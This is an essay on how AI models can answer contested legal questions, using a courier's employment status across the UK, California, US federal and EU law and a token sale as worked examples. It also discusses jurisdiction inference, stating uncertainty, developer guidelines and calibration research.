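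Challenges that have already failed must not count as "live", or the model will create false balance. A challenge is live if a body with power to change the answer is still considering it, or if authorities of equal rank disagree and no higher one has chosen between them. The disagreement between Torres and Rakoff is live by this test, but the argument that a drone is not an "aircraft" under American aviation law is not, because an appeals court has rejected it.

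The method has a gap in cases like Ben's purchase, where there is no binding position to report. *Howey* binds everyone, but it does not clearly decide his case. The SEC's interpretation is the closest thing to an official answer, and a model could easily present it as binding. The model should instead tell Ben that the trial judges have disagreed, and attribute the SEC's view to the SEC.

Attribution also reduces the advantage that current officeholders have, although it doesn't remove it. Many answers still put the current commissioners' position first, and readers may remember little else. But a user who reads "the SEC has taken the view since March 2026 that..." rather than "LRD is not a security" can see whose view it is and how recently it changed.

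Letting a model choose the strongest challenge gives some power back to its developer, since the model might pick a weak challenge to a position the developer likes. A developer can reduce that risk by publishing the rule its model uses, such as preferring a conflicting ruling over a pending appeal, and a pending appeal over a dissenting opinion. Outsiders could then check whether the model follows it. But this rule favors people who can afford to go to court. Ripple paid for years of litigation, and its argument now appears in a judgment that a model will find. Couriers with an equally good argument may never have had the money to take it to court. Where the formal sources contain no challenge, the model should also look at arguments from unions, consumer groups and other affected people, and report that no court has yet considered them.

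## How the answer changes from place to place

The effect of place on a courier's status is easiest to see if the facts stay the same. Suppose that Tomas delivers restaurant meals by bicycle through an invented app called Pannier, on these terms:

- Pannier sets the fee for each delivery and collects the customer's payment.
- Tomas logs on when he likes and may refuse any job, but the app offers fewer jobs to couriers who refuse often.
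- Pannier can suspend his account if his ratings fall.
- He must make the deliveries himself, on his own bicycle.
- He may work for rival apps, but he has no delivery business of his own.
- His contract calls him an independent contractor.

### The United Kingdom's middle status

British employment law divides working people into three main groups, while many countries use two. Employees have the fullest rights, including protection from unfair dismissal, and people who run their own businesses have few. A "worker" falls between them and can claim the minimum wage and paid holiday but generally not unfair dismissal. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a person who isn't an employee is still a worker if he has agreed to do work personally for someone who is not a client or customer of his own business.

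In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that Uber's drivers were workers. Uber had argued that it was only a booking agent and that each driver made a separate contract with each passenger. The court looked at how the work was done rather than starting from the written terms, because Uber had drafted them and Parliament had passed the statute to protect people with little power over such terms. Uber set the fares, dictated the contract, penalised drivers who turned down too many trips, used ratings to manage them, and kept their contact with passengers to a minimum.

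Most of this is true of Pannier as well, so Tomas is probably a worker in London. The court also held that Uber's drivers were working whenever they were logged on in their area and willing to take trips, so time spent waiting counted towards the minimum wage. That part may not apply to a courier logged on to two apps at once.

The answer could be the opposite if Pannier genuinely let Tomas send someone else in his place, because he would then have trouble showing that he had agreed to work personally. In 2023 the same court held that Deliveroo's riders were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of trade union rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, mainly because they were free to send substitutes.

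### California's rule and its exception

California starts from the opposite presumption. Under the ABC test, which its Supreme Court adopted in *Dynamex* (2018) and its legislature wrote into statute the next year, a person who works for a company is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

- **A:** the person is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact
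- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the company's business
- **C:** the person customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

Pannier would almost certainly fail this test. It could argue that deliveries are outside its usual business because it is a technology company, but it earns its money from them. Tomas has no delivery business of his own, so Pannier would fail on C even if a judge accepted its argument on B.

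But the ABC test does not decide Tomas's case, because in November 2020 California's voters approved Proposition 22, an exception for app-based drivers and couriers, including those who deliver by bicycle. Under it, a courier is an independent contractor if the company does not set his hours, does not require him to accept particular jobs to keep his access to the app, lets him work for rival apps, and lets him do any other lawful work. In return, the company must provide some benefits, including guaranteed earnings of 120% of the minimum wage. The guarantee covers only the time between accepting a job and finishing it, so Tomas could earn nothing in Los Angeles for an hour spent waiting for his next order, while in London he could earn the minimum wage for that hour.

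Pannier seems to meet the four conditions, though the freedom to refuse jobs is doubtful. Offering fewer jobs to couriers who often refuse them is probably compatible with that freedom, but suspending them for refusing might not be. An AI system should therefore ask Tomas what happens to his account when he turns down work, not only whether he can turn it down.

The California Supreme Court upheld Proposition 22 in *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024). The challengers had argued that voters could not take drivers out of the state's compensation scheme for injured workers, because the state constitution gives the legislature power over it. The court held that the measure is valid on this point, but the case was not about whether any particular company meets the four conditions.

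A model could easily get this wrong by relying on its training data. Lawyers and journalists wrote a great deal about the ABC test between 2018 and 2020, and nearly all of it supports the conclusion that Tomas is an employee. The test also still applies to most other work in California.

### American federal law

Federal law would also apply to Tomas, and Proposition 22 cannot remove rights that Congress has granted. The federal minimum wage statute covers employees, and courts decide who is an employee by asking whether, as a matter of economic reality, the person depends on the company for work or is in business for himself.

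The Department of Labor issued a rule in 2024 that lists six factors to consider:

- the chance to make a profit or loss through managerial skill
- the investments of each side
- how permanent the relationship is
- how much control the company has
- whether the work is integral to the company's business
- the worker's skill and initiative.

No factor is decisive. In May 2025 the department told its investigators to stop applying the rule while it reconsidered whether to keep it, so a model has to check which version is in force before it cites the list. The courts' underlying question is older than the rule and doesn't depend on it.

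The factors conflict for Tomas. His work is integral to Pannier's business, he can raise his earnings only by riding more, and the company sets the fee. But he chooses his hours, owns the bicycle and can work for competitors. In 2024, two federal juries in Philadelphia heard a claim by drivers for Uber's limousine service, and neither could agree on whether the drivers were employees. The category is fully contested here, and his status under the federal statute is uncertain.

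### The European presumption of employment

The EU's Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) requires member states to make it easier for people like Tomas to establish their status. Governments must pass national laws to carry out a directive, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and that the European Commission estimates companies wrongly classify one in five of them as independent contractors.

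The directive relies on a rebuttable presumption. Tomas first has to point to "facts indicating direction and control", such as Pannier's fees, its ratings and its power to suspend him. Using the app is not enough by itself. If he points to such facts, the law presumes that he is an employee. Pannier can rebut the presumption only by proving that the relationship is not one of employment as national law defines it, so Tomas wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

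Global Workplace Law and Policy's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* (2025) explains that the directive obliges each EU state to create its own presumption, in line with its own concept of employment. The same facts can therefore lead to different results in two states that have both followed the directive. The Commission's 2021 proposal had contained a single presumption for the whole EU, triggered by a short list of indicators. Ogletree, an employment law firm, adds that the directive's presumption does not apply to proceedings about tax, social security or crime, although a state may choose to extend it. For contracts that began before the deadline of 2 December 2026, it covers only the period from that date.

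Under Estonia's law, for example, a courier who thinks his work resembles ordinary employment can demand a contract that matches it, as Tähismaa (2026) reported in *Valitsus* when the government approved the bill in August. If the platform refuses, he can go to a labour dispute committee or a court, where the platform must prove that he is an independent service provider. Erkki Keldo, the minister responsible, said that the aim was not to force anyone into employment, and that what counts is how the work is really done, whatever the contract is called.

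The presumption may change less than its supporters hope. Two large platforms, Bolt and Wolt, told the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости that they expected to carry on much as before (*Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt*, 2026). An earlier article in the paper, *Курьеры и таксисты платформ* (2026), reported on a legal analysis which found that most European court disputes had ended with the person being ruled an employee, after which the platforms changed how they organised the work. A ruling may therefore be a poor guide once the company has changed its terms, even in the same country.

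The table sets out how Tomas would fare under each of these laws.

| Law | Test | Who has to prove it | Tomas's probable status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Does he work personally for someone who is not his own client or customer? | Tomas | Worker |
| California, ABC test | Is he free from control, outside the usual business, and running his own trade? | Pannier, on all three | Employee, if Proposition 22 did not apply |
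| California, Proposition 22 | Is he free to choose his hours, refuse jobs, use rival apps and do other work? | Probably Pannier | Independent contractor |
| US federal minimum wage law | Does he depend economically on Pannier? | Usually Tomas | Uncertain |
| EU state with a law under the directive | Do the facts indicate direction and control? | Tomas shows the facts, then Pannier must disprove employment | Employee, unless Pannier rebuts the presumption |
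| EU state without one | The existing national test | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |

### Which states met the deadline

Published counts of the EU states that met the deadline differ by one. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. On 3 December, Stawiska (2026) counted four in the EUobserver article *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on that article, lists those three and Lithuania.

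The extra state is Lithuania, whose parliament adopted the changes to the labour code by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The counts differ because the parliament's press release, carried in ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, appeared on the afternoon of 1 December, hours after Simet and Bacciarelli's article. The correct figure for states that had adopted a law by the deadline is therefore four. A model that found both counts and answered "three or four, depending on the source" would be treating an outdated figure as a rival opinion.

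A law can be adopted before it takes effect. The Lithuanian changes start to apply in January, as the 15min headline *Nuo sausio* ("from January") indicates. A courier in Vilnius who asked in the first week of December whether he could use the new rules would need to hear that they existed but would not apply for a few weeks. Slovakia's president had signed its law by 14 October, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026). That law requires platforms to report their activity to the national labour inspectorate, including how many people they use and what they earn.

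Italy is the least clear of the four. It first issued an emergency decree on fair pay and digital labour exploitation on 30 April 2026, which became permanent in June (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Testo del decreto-legge 30 aprile 2026, n. 62*, 2026). The union federation CGIL (2026) told parliament that the decree's treatment of platform work was partial and did not properly reflect the directive's presumption or its reversal of the burden of proof. A separate decree to carry out the directive was still a draft when the government sent it to parliament on 31 July (Camera dei deputati, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831*, 2026). Another union, USB, complained in *Rider il nodo decisivo è riconoscere il lavoro subordinato* that the planned decree merely referred back to the presumption in the earlier one. Both news counts include Italy, but they count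 adopted laws and don't measure whether those laws do what the directive requires, which is what the unions dispute. The European Commission said in its *Answer for question E-001243/25* (2025) that after the deadline it would assess whether each state had carried out the directive completely and correctly.

The other 23 states are at different stages. Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving employment status to people who work through platforms, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Around ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Finland's government sent its bill to parliament only on 5 November, according to Tiedonantaja's *PAM tiukkana esityksestä alustatyölaiksi* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight states, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

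### A courier in a late state

Suppose Tomas works in Lyon. France's labour minister had said in advance that the country would miss the deadline, and in the first week of December no French law carried out the directive. Although the deadline has passed, Tomas does not have the benefit of the presumption. Under the settled case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company, so he could not go to a French court and demand that Pannier rebut a presumption that France has not enacted.

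The deadline still has some legal effect for him. Once it has passed, national courts must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can without contradicting a statute's clear meaning, which could help him if a French rule is open to two readings. He might also be able to sue the French state for losses caused by its failure to act, though few couriers could afford such a case. He would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give him rights, and a direct link between the breach and his loss.

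EU judges can also fine the state. Simet and Bacciarelli mention that the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for adopting a directive on whistle-blowers late. The money does not go to the people who went without protection.

Tomas also keeps his rights under existing national law, which are considerable in many late states. France's highest civil court treated a delivery rider as an employee in 2018 and an Uber driver as one in 2020. Spain's Supreme Court did the same for a Glovo courier in 2020, and Spain passed its own "riders' law" the next year. A model that answered only "the directive does not protect you yet" could discourage a courier with a good case under the older rules. The stakes are high in France, where a survey of about 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, found that they earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

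Existing rules need the same care as new ones. In September 2021 an Amsterdam court held that Uber's drivers were employees. *Another win for workers* (Toh, 2021) describes how the judges looked for work, wages and authority, and found authority in the algorithm, which allocated rides, set prices and disciplined drivers through ratings. They called this a "modern relationship of authority". Tomas could make the same argument about Pannier. But Uber immediately announced an appeal, so the ruling may not have been final.

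In Germany, a food courier may want to know who his employer is rather than whether he is an employee or a contractor. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) is about couriers who work for subcontractors of the platforms. Such a courier may already have an employment contract, so even an accurate answer about employees and contractors would not help him much. Germany's upper house of parliament has suggested requiring the platforms to employ couriers directly.

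A courier who has been locked out of his account may have a complaint under existing law whether or not he is an employee. In August 2026, before the directive's deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

### Finding out where the user works

A model can learn the jurisdiction because the user states it, because the context implies it, or because the model asks.

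A direct statement is the easiest of these to use and the most reliable, but it may be too broad or name the wrong place. "I'm in the US" leaves out the state, which determines whether Proposition 22 is relevant, and "I'm in the EU" leaves out the country, which determines most of the applicable law. A user may also name the country where he lives, or where the app's owner has its office, when the applicable law depends on where he makes the deliveries.

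The name of a city, court, tax form or benefit office is strong evidence of which place a user is asking about. An operator's instructions may also specify that a service is only for customers in one country. Currency is weaker evidence, since more than twenty countries use the euro and several use a dollar. A phone's location data shows where the person is, but they may be on holiday, and some people would rather a chatbot did not use this data.

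Language is among the weakest clues to which country's law applies, and it is especially unreliable for couriers, many of whom are migrants. The Estonian newspaper that interviewed Bolt and Wolt publishes in Russian, and in November 2026 it explained the country's new law in *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). A courier in Tallinn who asked a chatbot the same question in Russian would need an answer based on Estonian law, not Russia's labour code. A question in Spanish could come from Spain, Mexico or Texas, and one in German from any of three countries with different labour laws. English can lead to a similar mistake, because so much legal writing in English is American that a model may treat American law as the default. People who work outside the country where they learned their language would get wrong answers most frequently, and they are often the least able to notice the errors.

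Some familiar words also have different legal meanings in different places. In London, "worker" is a legal status as well as the ordinary word it is in Los Angeles. A user who writes "I know I'm a worker, but am I an employee?" has probably been reading about British law. A model that misses this may treat the two words as synonyms and reassure him that he has rights that British law gives only to employees.

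Asking users where they live avoids most of these errors, but it delays the answer, and some users will give up. It also seems inattentive when the user has already mentioned Manchester. The model should therefore first check whether the answer would differ between the places the user might plausibly live. If a courier asks what records to keep in case of a dispute, then wherever he lives, the model can tell him to save a record of his hours, payments and messages.

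### When to ask first

A little arithmetic helps to show when a guess is acceptable. Let *q* be the chance that the model has inferred the right place, *L* the loss to the user from acting on the wrong country's law, and *a* the cost of asking. Guessing without mentioning it is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × L < a.

If the loss would be a hundred times the cost of a question, the model has to be more than 99% sure. It can do better by stating its assumption at the start, as in "Assuming you ride in Spain...", because most users whose country is different will then notice. If only a share *s* of them overlook the statement, the condition becomes

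(1 − q) × s × L < a.

If *q* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.2, a loss of 20*a* gives an expected loss of 0.4*a*, which is less than *a*, so the model should answer and state its assumption. A loss of 100*a* gives an expected loss of 2*a*, so the model should ask first. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely in a conversation, but the comparison explains why the same model might reasonably guess when a student is curious about gig work and ask when a courier is about to sign a settlement.

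The model should ask where someone is before answering if a wrong answer could lead them to miss a deadline, give up a claim, resign or sign something. It should also ask when the person could plausibly be in too many places to cover. A courier who mentions only euros, for example, could be in many different countries, and a list of their laws would not help him.

Short answers for each likely place are better when there are only two or three, when the question is fairly general, or when the user cannot easily reply, as with a one-off email from a company's system. For Tomas, such an answer might be: "In the UK you are probably a 'worker', with a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay. In California you are probably an independent contractor with some guaranteed benefits. Which of these applies to you, or are you somewhere else?" Tomas can read this in a few seconds, and he learns that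 the place matters, which he may not have known.

When a reply covers several places, readers tend to remember the answer they hoped for, so a courier in Los Angeles might come away with the British one. Each answer should begin by naming the place it applies to, and the model should leave out places that it has no reason to think likely. Adding American law to every reply would again make it the default, which the model is supposed to avoid.

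### Tests of jurisdiction errors

*Place Matters* (2025), by Damian Curran and colleagues, found that leading commercial models invented legal content at significantly different rates for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The researchers took situations from Reddit posts by people seeking legal advice on family, housing, employment, crime and traffic. They asked the models to summarise the relevant law in each city, then checked the summaries by hand for invented content. Using the same situations in all three cities makes the comparison fairer than setting a different exam for each country.

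They also asked a model the same question several times and found that it invented information less often when it gave its most common answer more consistently. Repeating questions might therefore help identify countries where a model's answers about the law are unreliable, though, like paraphrase tests, it would miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

All three cities are large, wealthy and English-speaking, so the study probably understates the gap between Los Angeles and a place like Vilnius. An older American study, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, tested models on real federal cases. The models did better on cases from the U.S. Supreme Court than on those from trial courts, and better on cases from the appeals courts covering New York and California than on those from appeals courts in the middle of the country. Those models are long out of date,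 but the likely explanation, that models are most accurate on the law people write about most, would apply to small legal systems too.

Neither study shows how often a model assumes American law when the user has not named a place, because both supplied the court or city. Neither was designed to measure how often models mix rules from two systems in one answer. These two errors appear not to have been tested directly, although they are the ones that would most often mislead someone like Tomas. In the survey by Patel and colleagues, the models' typical answers matched two American rules, but this is a hint at most because the survey did not vary the country.

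It would not be hard to test this directly. Researchers could take a case like Tomas's and write versions that name the country, versions that give only indirect clues, such as a city or a price in pounds, and versions that give no clue. They could then translate each version, so that some couriers in Tallinn write in Estonian and others in Russian. A lawyer from the country concerned would record which law the model applied in each answer, whether it stated that assumption, and whether any rule came from another country. The test should include questions on which the countries agree, because otherwise a model that always asked for the location would look better than it is. Results should be reported separately for each country, since an average across all users would mostly reflect the countries with the most users.

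### Work that crosses borders

Some users have links with several countries. Suppose Tomas lives in Bratislava and travels to Vienna each morning to deliver meals for Pannier, an Estonian company. He consults a chatbot owned by a firm in California. Slovakia and Estonia were among the four states that met the deadline, but Austria was not.

The best starting point is Austria, where Tomas works. The EU's rules on conflicts of law let the parties to an employment contract choose which law governs it, but that choice cannot deprive the employee of protections he would have under the law of the country where he habitually works. If Pannier's terms specify Estonian law, Austria's mandatory protections still apply, and Estonian law might give him something more. Applying the rule is circular, however, because it protects people with employment contracts, and whether Tomas has one is the point in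 dispute. A court would have to take a preliminary view of his status to decide which law determines it.

The directive makes these protections harder to avoid. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), it covers platform work done in the EU wherever the platform has its headquarters, and it requires platforms to declare the work in the country where it is done, including in cross-border cases. Pannier could not escape it by moving its headquarters to Singapore. But Tomas would still be waiting for Austria to pass its law. Separate EU rules decide which country insures him for sickness and pensions, and that could be Slovakia if he also made enough deliveries in Bratislava.

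The place of work is less obvious when people work online. A translator in Manila who takes jobs from Parisian clients through an American website does the work in the Philippines, so the directive does not cover her. Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify a new treaty on platform work from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The treaty could help workers like her, but only in countries that ratify it.

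Where the chatbot's operator is based doesn't affect whether Tomas is an employee, but it may affect the answer he gets if the Californian firm tested its system mainly on American questions or wrote its instructions with American users in mind. An operator that offers such a service abroad should at least have the model ask where the user works. In Tomas's case the question has to mention work, because if the model asked "Where are you?" while he was at home in the evening, he would answer "Bratislava".

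## How to state the uncertainty

A model that knows which country's law applies still has to tell the user how firm its answer is. A useful statement of legal uncertainty has five parts:

- the best current answer
- the place and date it holds for
- the exact point in dispute
- the facts that would change the answer
- the event that would settle the dispute.

The best answer comes first because the user has to do something, even if only wait. Later readers can use the date to decide when to check again. Naming the disputed point keeps users from doubting points that nobody disputes. The facts let users correct a wrong assumption or change their plans. For example, someone who knows that an appeal court will rule in the spring can decide whether to wait for the ruling.

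The disclaimer "This is a complex and evolving area of law, so please consult a professional" has none of these parts. One way to test such a sentence is to check whether it would fit other questions equally well. This one fits questions about a courier's employment status, a drone over a garden and a nurse's contract, so the reader learns nothing about any of them from it. If a model is as likely to add the disclaimer when the law is settled as when it is open, a reader who sees it has no reason to change her view of how open the question is.

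### Three replies to a founder

Suppose that Nadia, the founder of the invented start-up Larder, asks a chatbot on 5 December 2026, before the launch of her LRD token, whether the token is a security. She pastes in the white paper and says that Larder is in New York and will sell $10 million of tokens to American buyers.

One reply is too sure:

> No. LRD is a utility token, and the SEC said in March 2026 that most tokens of this kind are not securities. You can go ahead with the launch.

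This applies the SEC's view of the token to the launch, which is a separate question. If Nadia relied on the reply, she could make an unregistered offering, and her buyers could sue to get their money back.

Another reply only hedges:

> Whether a token is a security depends on many factors, and the law differs between jurisdictions. I am not a lawyer and this is not legal advice. You should consult a qualified attorney.

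Every sentence is true, but Nadia probably knew it all before she asked. She still doesn't know whether the launch is risky or what to ask the attorney.

The table gives a better reply in full, with the purpose of each part.

| Reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Your planned launch probably counts as selling a security, so don't take any money until you have registered the sale or confirmed that an exemption covers it." | Gives the best current answer and its practical consequence |
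| "That is my reading of US federal law on 5 December 2026. State laws may add requirements." | Gives the place and date |
| "The SEC's view since March is that a token like LRD is not itself a security. That doesn't help with the launch, because your buyers would be relying on the work your white paper promises." | Separates two questions that Nadia had merged, and attributes the official view |
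| "Judges disagree about later sales on an exchange, where buyers can't tell who is selling. Two judges in Manhattan took opposite approaches in 2023, and no higher court has chosen between them." | Names the point in dispute |
| "The case for calling the launch a securities sale would be weaker if the network were already running, or if you sold only to restaurants that needed LRD for fees." | Gives the facts that would change the answer |
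| "An appeals court or Congress could settle the exchange question. The SEC proposed new exemptions in August but has not adopted them, so don't rely on them yet." | Says what would settle it, and keeps a proposal apart from the law in force |
| "Before you publish the white paper, ask a securities lawyer which existing exemption fits a $10 million sale. Bring the white paper, your timetable and a list of intended buyers." | Turns the referral into a question that a lawyer can answer quickly |

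The word "probably" in the first row applies only to the launch. The judges disagree only about exchange sales, so their dispute doesn't make the advice about the launch any vaguer. If the chatbot could not search for recent rulings, it should say so. A curious student would need only the first two rows and perhaps the fourth.

### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version tells models to provide information on legal, medical and financial matters, but not "definitive advice" that a licensed professional would be better placed to give (OpenAI, 2025). It also tells them to add a short disclaimer or suggest qualified help.

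In the two worked examples under this rule, the violating replies resemble the bad replies to Nadia. When a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, a reply that only explains why the model can't advise is a violation. The approved reply also declines to give direct advice, but adds general information and offers to make the case for and against. When a user describes dizziness on standing up, "You have orthostatic hypotension" is a violation because it is a flat diagnosis. Neither example concerns law, and it isn't always clear what counts as "definitive". The good reply to Nadia applies the law to her facts, which looks like advice, but it says "probably" and gives her a question to take to a lawyer.

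Under a separate rule on uncertainty in general, a model should express doubt when doing so would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when the stakes are high. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works for an open legal question only if whoever grades the answers counts "no court has decided this" as a right answer, because otherwise a model would do best by picking a side.

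The rules also have different levels of authority. The rule on regulated advice is a default that an application's developer can switch off but an ordinary user cannot. A law firm's research tool could therefore give firmer answers. The rule on uncertainty is a weaker guideline, which users can override even without saying so directly.

In August 2026, OpenAI revised the Spec, clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October, it reorganised the Spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and care includes following professional norms.

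OpenAI's release notes for these two revisions don't mention regulated advice. This suggests that the rule remained but doesn't prove it, because the October note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions changes to "some behavioral defaults" without listing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle hard cases, which would include disputed legal categories.

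Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more weight on directness. It tells Claude to be calibrated about its confidence and to avoid deliberate vagueness, and it treats needless caveats as a failure. It also says Claude can offer advice that is frank and tailored to a person's situation, rather than driven by defensive caution. But Anthropic's usage policy requires businesses that offer legal guidance to consumers through Claude to have a qualified professional review the output and to disclose that they use AI.

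OpenAI's usage policies similarly prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*. Viral posts in 2025 took this for a new ban on legal advice. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, denied that it was one, and Roth quotes him in *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice* as saying that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed.

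These rules are hard to follow together. A direct answer about the user's own case helps her most, but it is also the most likely to cross into advice that requires a license. A reply of "See a lawyer" follows the rule on referrals but can leave every other rule unmet. The five-part statement reduces the conflict by letting a model be direct about what courts have decided and tentative about how they would treat the user. It can't remove the conflict, and a cautious developer could still object to the first sentence of the reply to Nadia.

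### How readers respond to doubt

In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right, apparently because they relied less on the engine's wrong answers. "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

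In legal answers, "I'm not sure" suggests that the model lacks knowledge. When the law itself is open, "it's not clear" is the accurate phrase, but readers seem to take less notice of it. They may be more likely to notice the uncertainty if the answer names who disagrees, as the reply to Nadia does with the two judges, though Kim's experiment did not test that.

Longer answers can also mislead. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated models' accuracy, and that longer explanations increased people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better. A detailed statement of uncertainty could therefore make a weak answer more persuasive just by making it longer.

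Eike Schneiders and colleagues (2025) showed laypeople legal advice written by lawyers and by a language model. Those who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. Since people will readily act on such advice, a model's wording has to show how uncertain its advice is.

Words such as "probably" mean different things to different readers. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested phrases from climate reports on people in 24 countries. The reports used "very likely" to mean a chance of at least 90%, but many readers took it to mean something much lower. Putting the numbers beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning. OpenAI nevertheless tells its models not to give percentages unless someone asks. That is reasonable while the models' percentages are unreliable, but a founder deciding whether to risk her company has good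 reason to ask for one.

### Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that language models seldom expressed uncertainty on their own. When asked to state their confidence, they were often too sure, and on average 47% of their high-confidence answers were wrong.

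*Large Legal Fictions*, the 2024 study of questions about American federal cases, found that models were overconfident about law too, and that Meta's Llama 2 was the worst of those tested. The models also tended to accept false premises. When asked why a judge had dissented from a decision the judge had actually joined, they often invented an explanation. A founder who asks how to word her website "since utility tokens are exempt" could lead a model into the same mistake. OpenAI's August 2026 revision addresses this mistake.

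These models are old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But both studies used questions with known answers, so neither shows whether a model can judge how likely a court is to extend a category to a new case.

Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of the problem to how developers mark tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses gets the highest score. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

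p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain. For contested categories, the test should also give a model credit for correctly reporting that the law is undecided.

### A probability is a forecast of a court

"There is a 70% chance that LRD is a security" is useful as a forecast of a court's ruling, because people can later check it against the ruling. As a measurement of the token, it could not be checked, because there is no hidden fact about LRD for someone to uncover. A follower of Dworkin could say that it expresses confidence in the right answer, but nobody can look that answer up.

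Oliver Wendell Holmes (1897) went further and defined law itself as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Hart objected that this can't be the judge's own view of the law, since a judge deciding a case isn't trying to predict her own ruling. Both can be right, for different readers. Nadia can use a forecast because she is planning around someone else's decision. A judge who asked the same chatbot would need the arguments on each side, and a forecast of her own ruling could only distort it.

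A forecast has to name an event that an outsider could check. For example, a system could say, "If the SEC sues Larder in the federal trial court in Manhattan over its exchange sales, and the court rules on the merits by the end of 2030, there is a 60% chance that the court will find that the sales were securities transactions." The condition matters because most disputes never reach a ruling. The chance that Larder will lose if sued is also different from the chance that anyone will sue. If the chance of a lawsuit is 5% and the chance of losing it is 80%, Nadia has a 4% chance of being sued and losing, but telling her that the sale is 96% likely to be lawful would be badly misleading.

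The Brier score is a common way to mark such forecasts. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance is *q*. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster does best by giving her honest estimate. If *q* is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 0.95 has an expected score of about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Under this rule, exaggerated confidence costs more than admitting ignorance.

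A test of a model's legal forecasts should measure more than calibration. The U.S. Supreme Court reverses the lower court in roughly two-thirds of the cases it decides, so a model that always forecast a 67% chance of reversal would be fairly well calibrated, but its forecasts would not distinguish one case from another. The test should also check whether the model gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It must use cases decided after the model was trained, because earlier results may be in the training data.

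Researchers were testing legal predictions long before chatbots. Theodore Ruger and colleagues (2004) compared forecasts for the Supreme Court's 2002 term. A statistical model based on six general features of each case, with no information about the legal arguments, predicted 75% of the results correctly, while legal experts predicted 59%. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers how likely they were to achieve their own minimum goal in a pending case, and found them overconfident on the whole.

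A model's scores on decided cases may not apply to Nadia's case. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties tend to settle when the result is predictable, so close cases are overrepresented among those that reach judgment. A model could be well calibrated on decided cases and still be wrong about easier questions that nobody litigates. Until a developer has published scores for the relevant kind of dispute, a model should describe any percentage it gives as a rough estimate and specify which ruling it is predicting.

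### The pull of the asker's side

If Tomas, the courier who works through the Pannier app, asks whether he is an employee under the federal minimum wage law, an AI system should give him the same estimate it would give Pannier's lawyer on the same facts. OpenAI's rule is that the facts in a reply to an objective question should not vary with how the user phrases it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the October 2026 revision of the Spec also tells models not to give people the answer they seem to want, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

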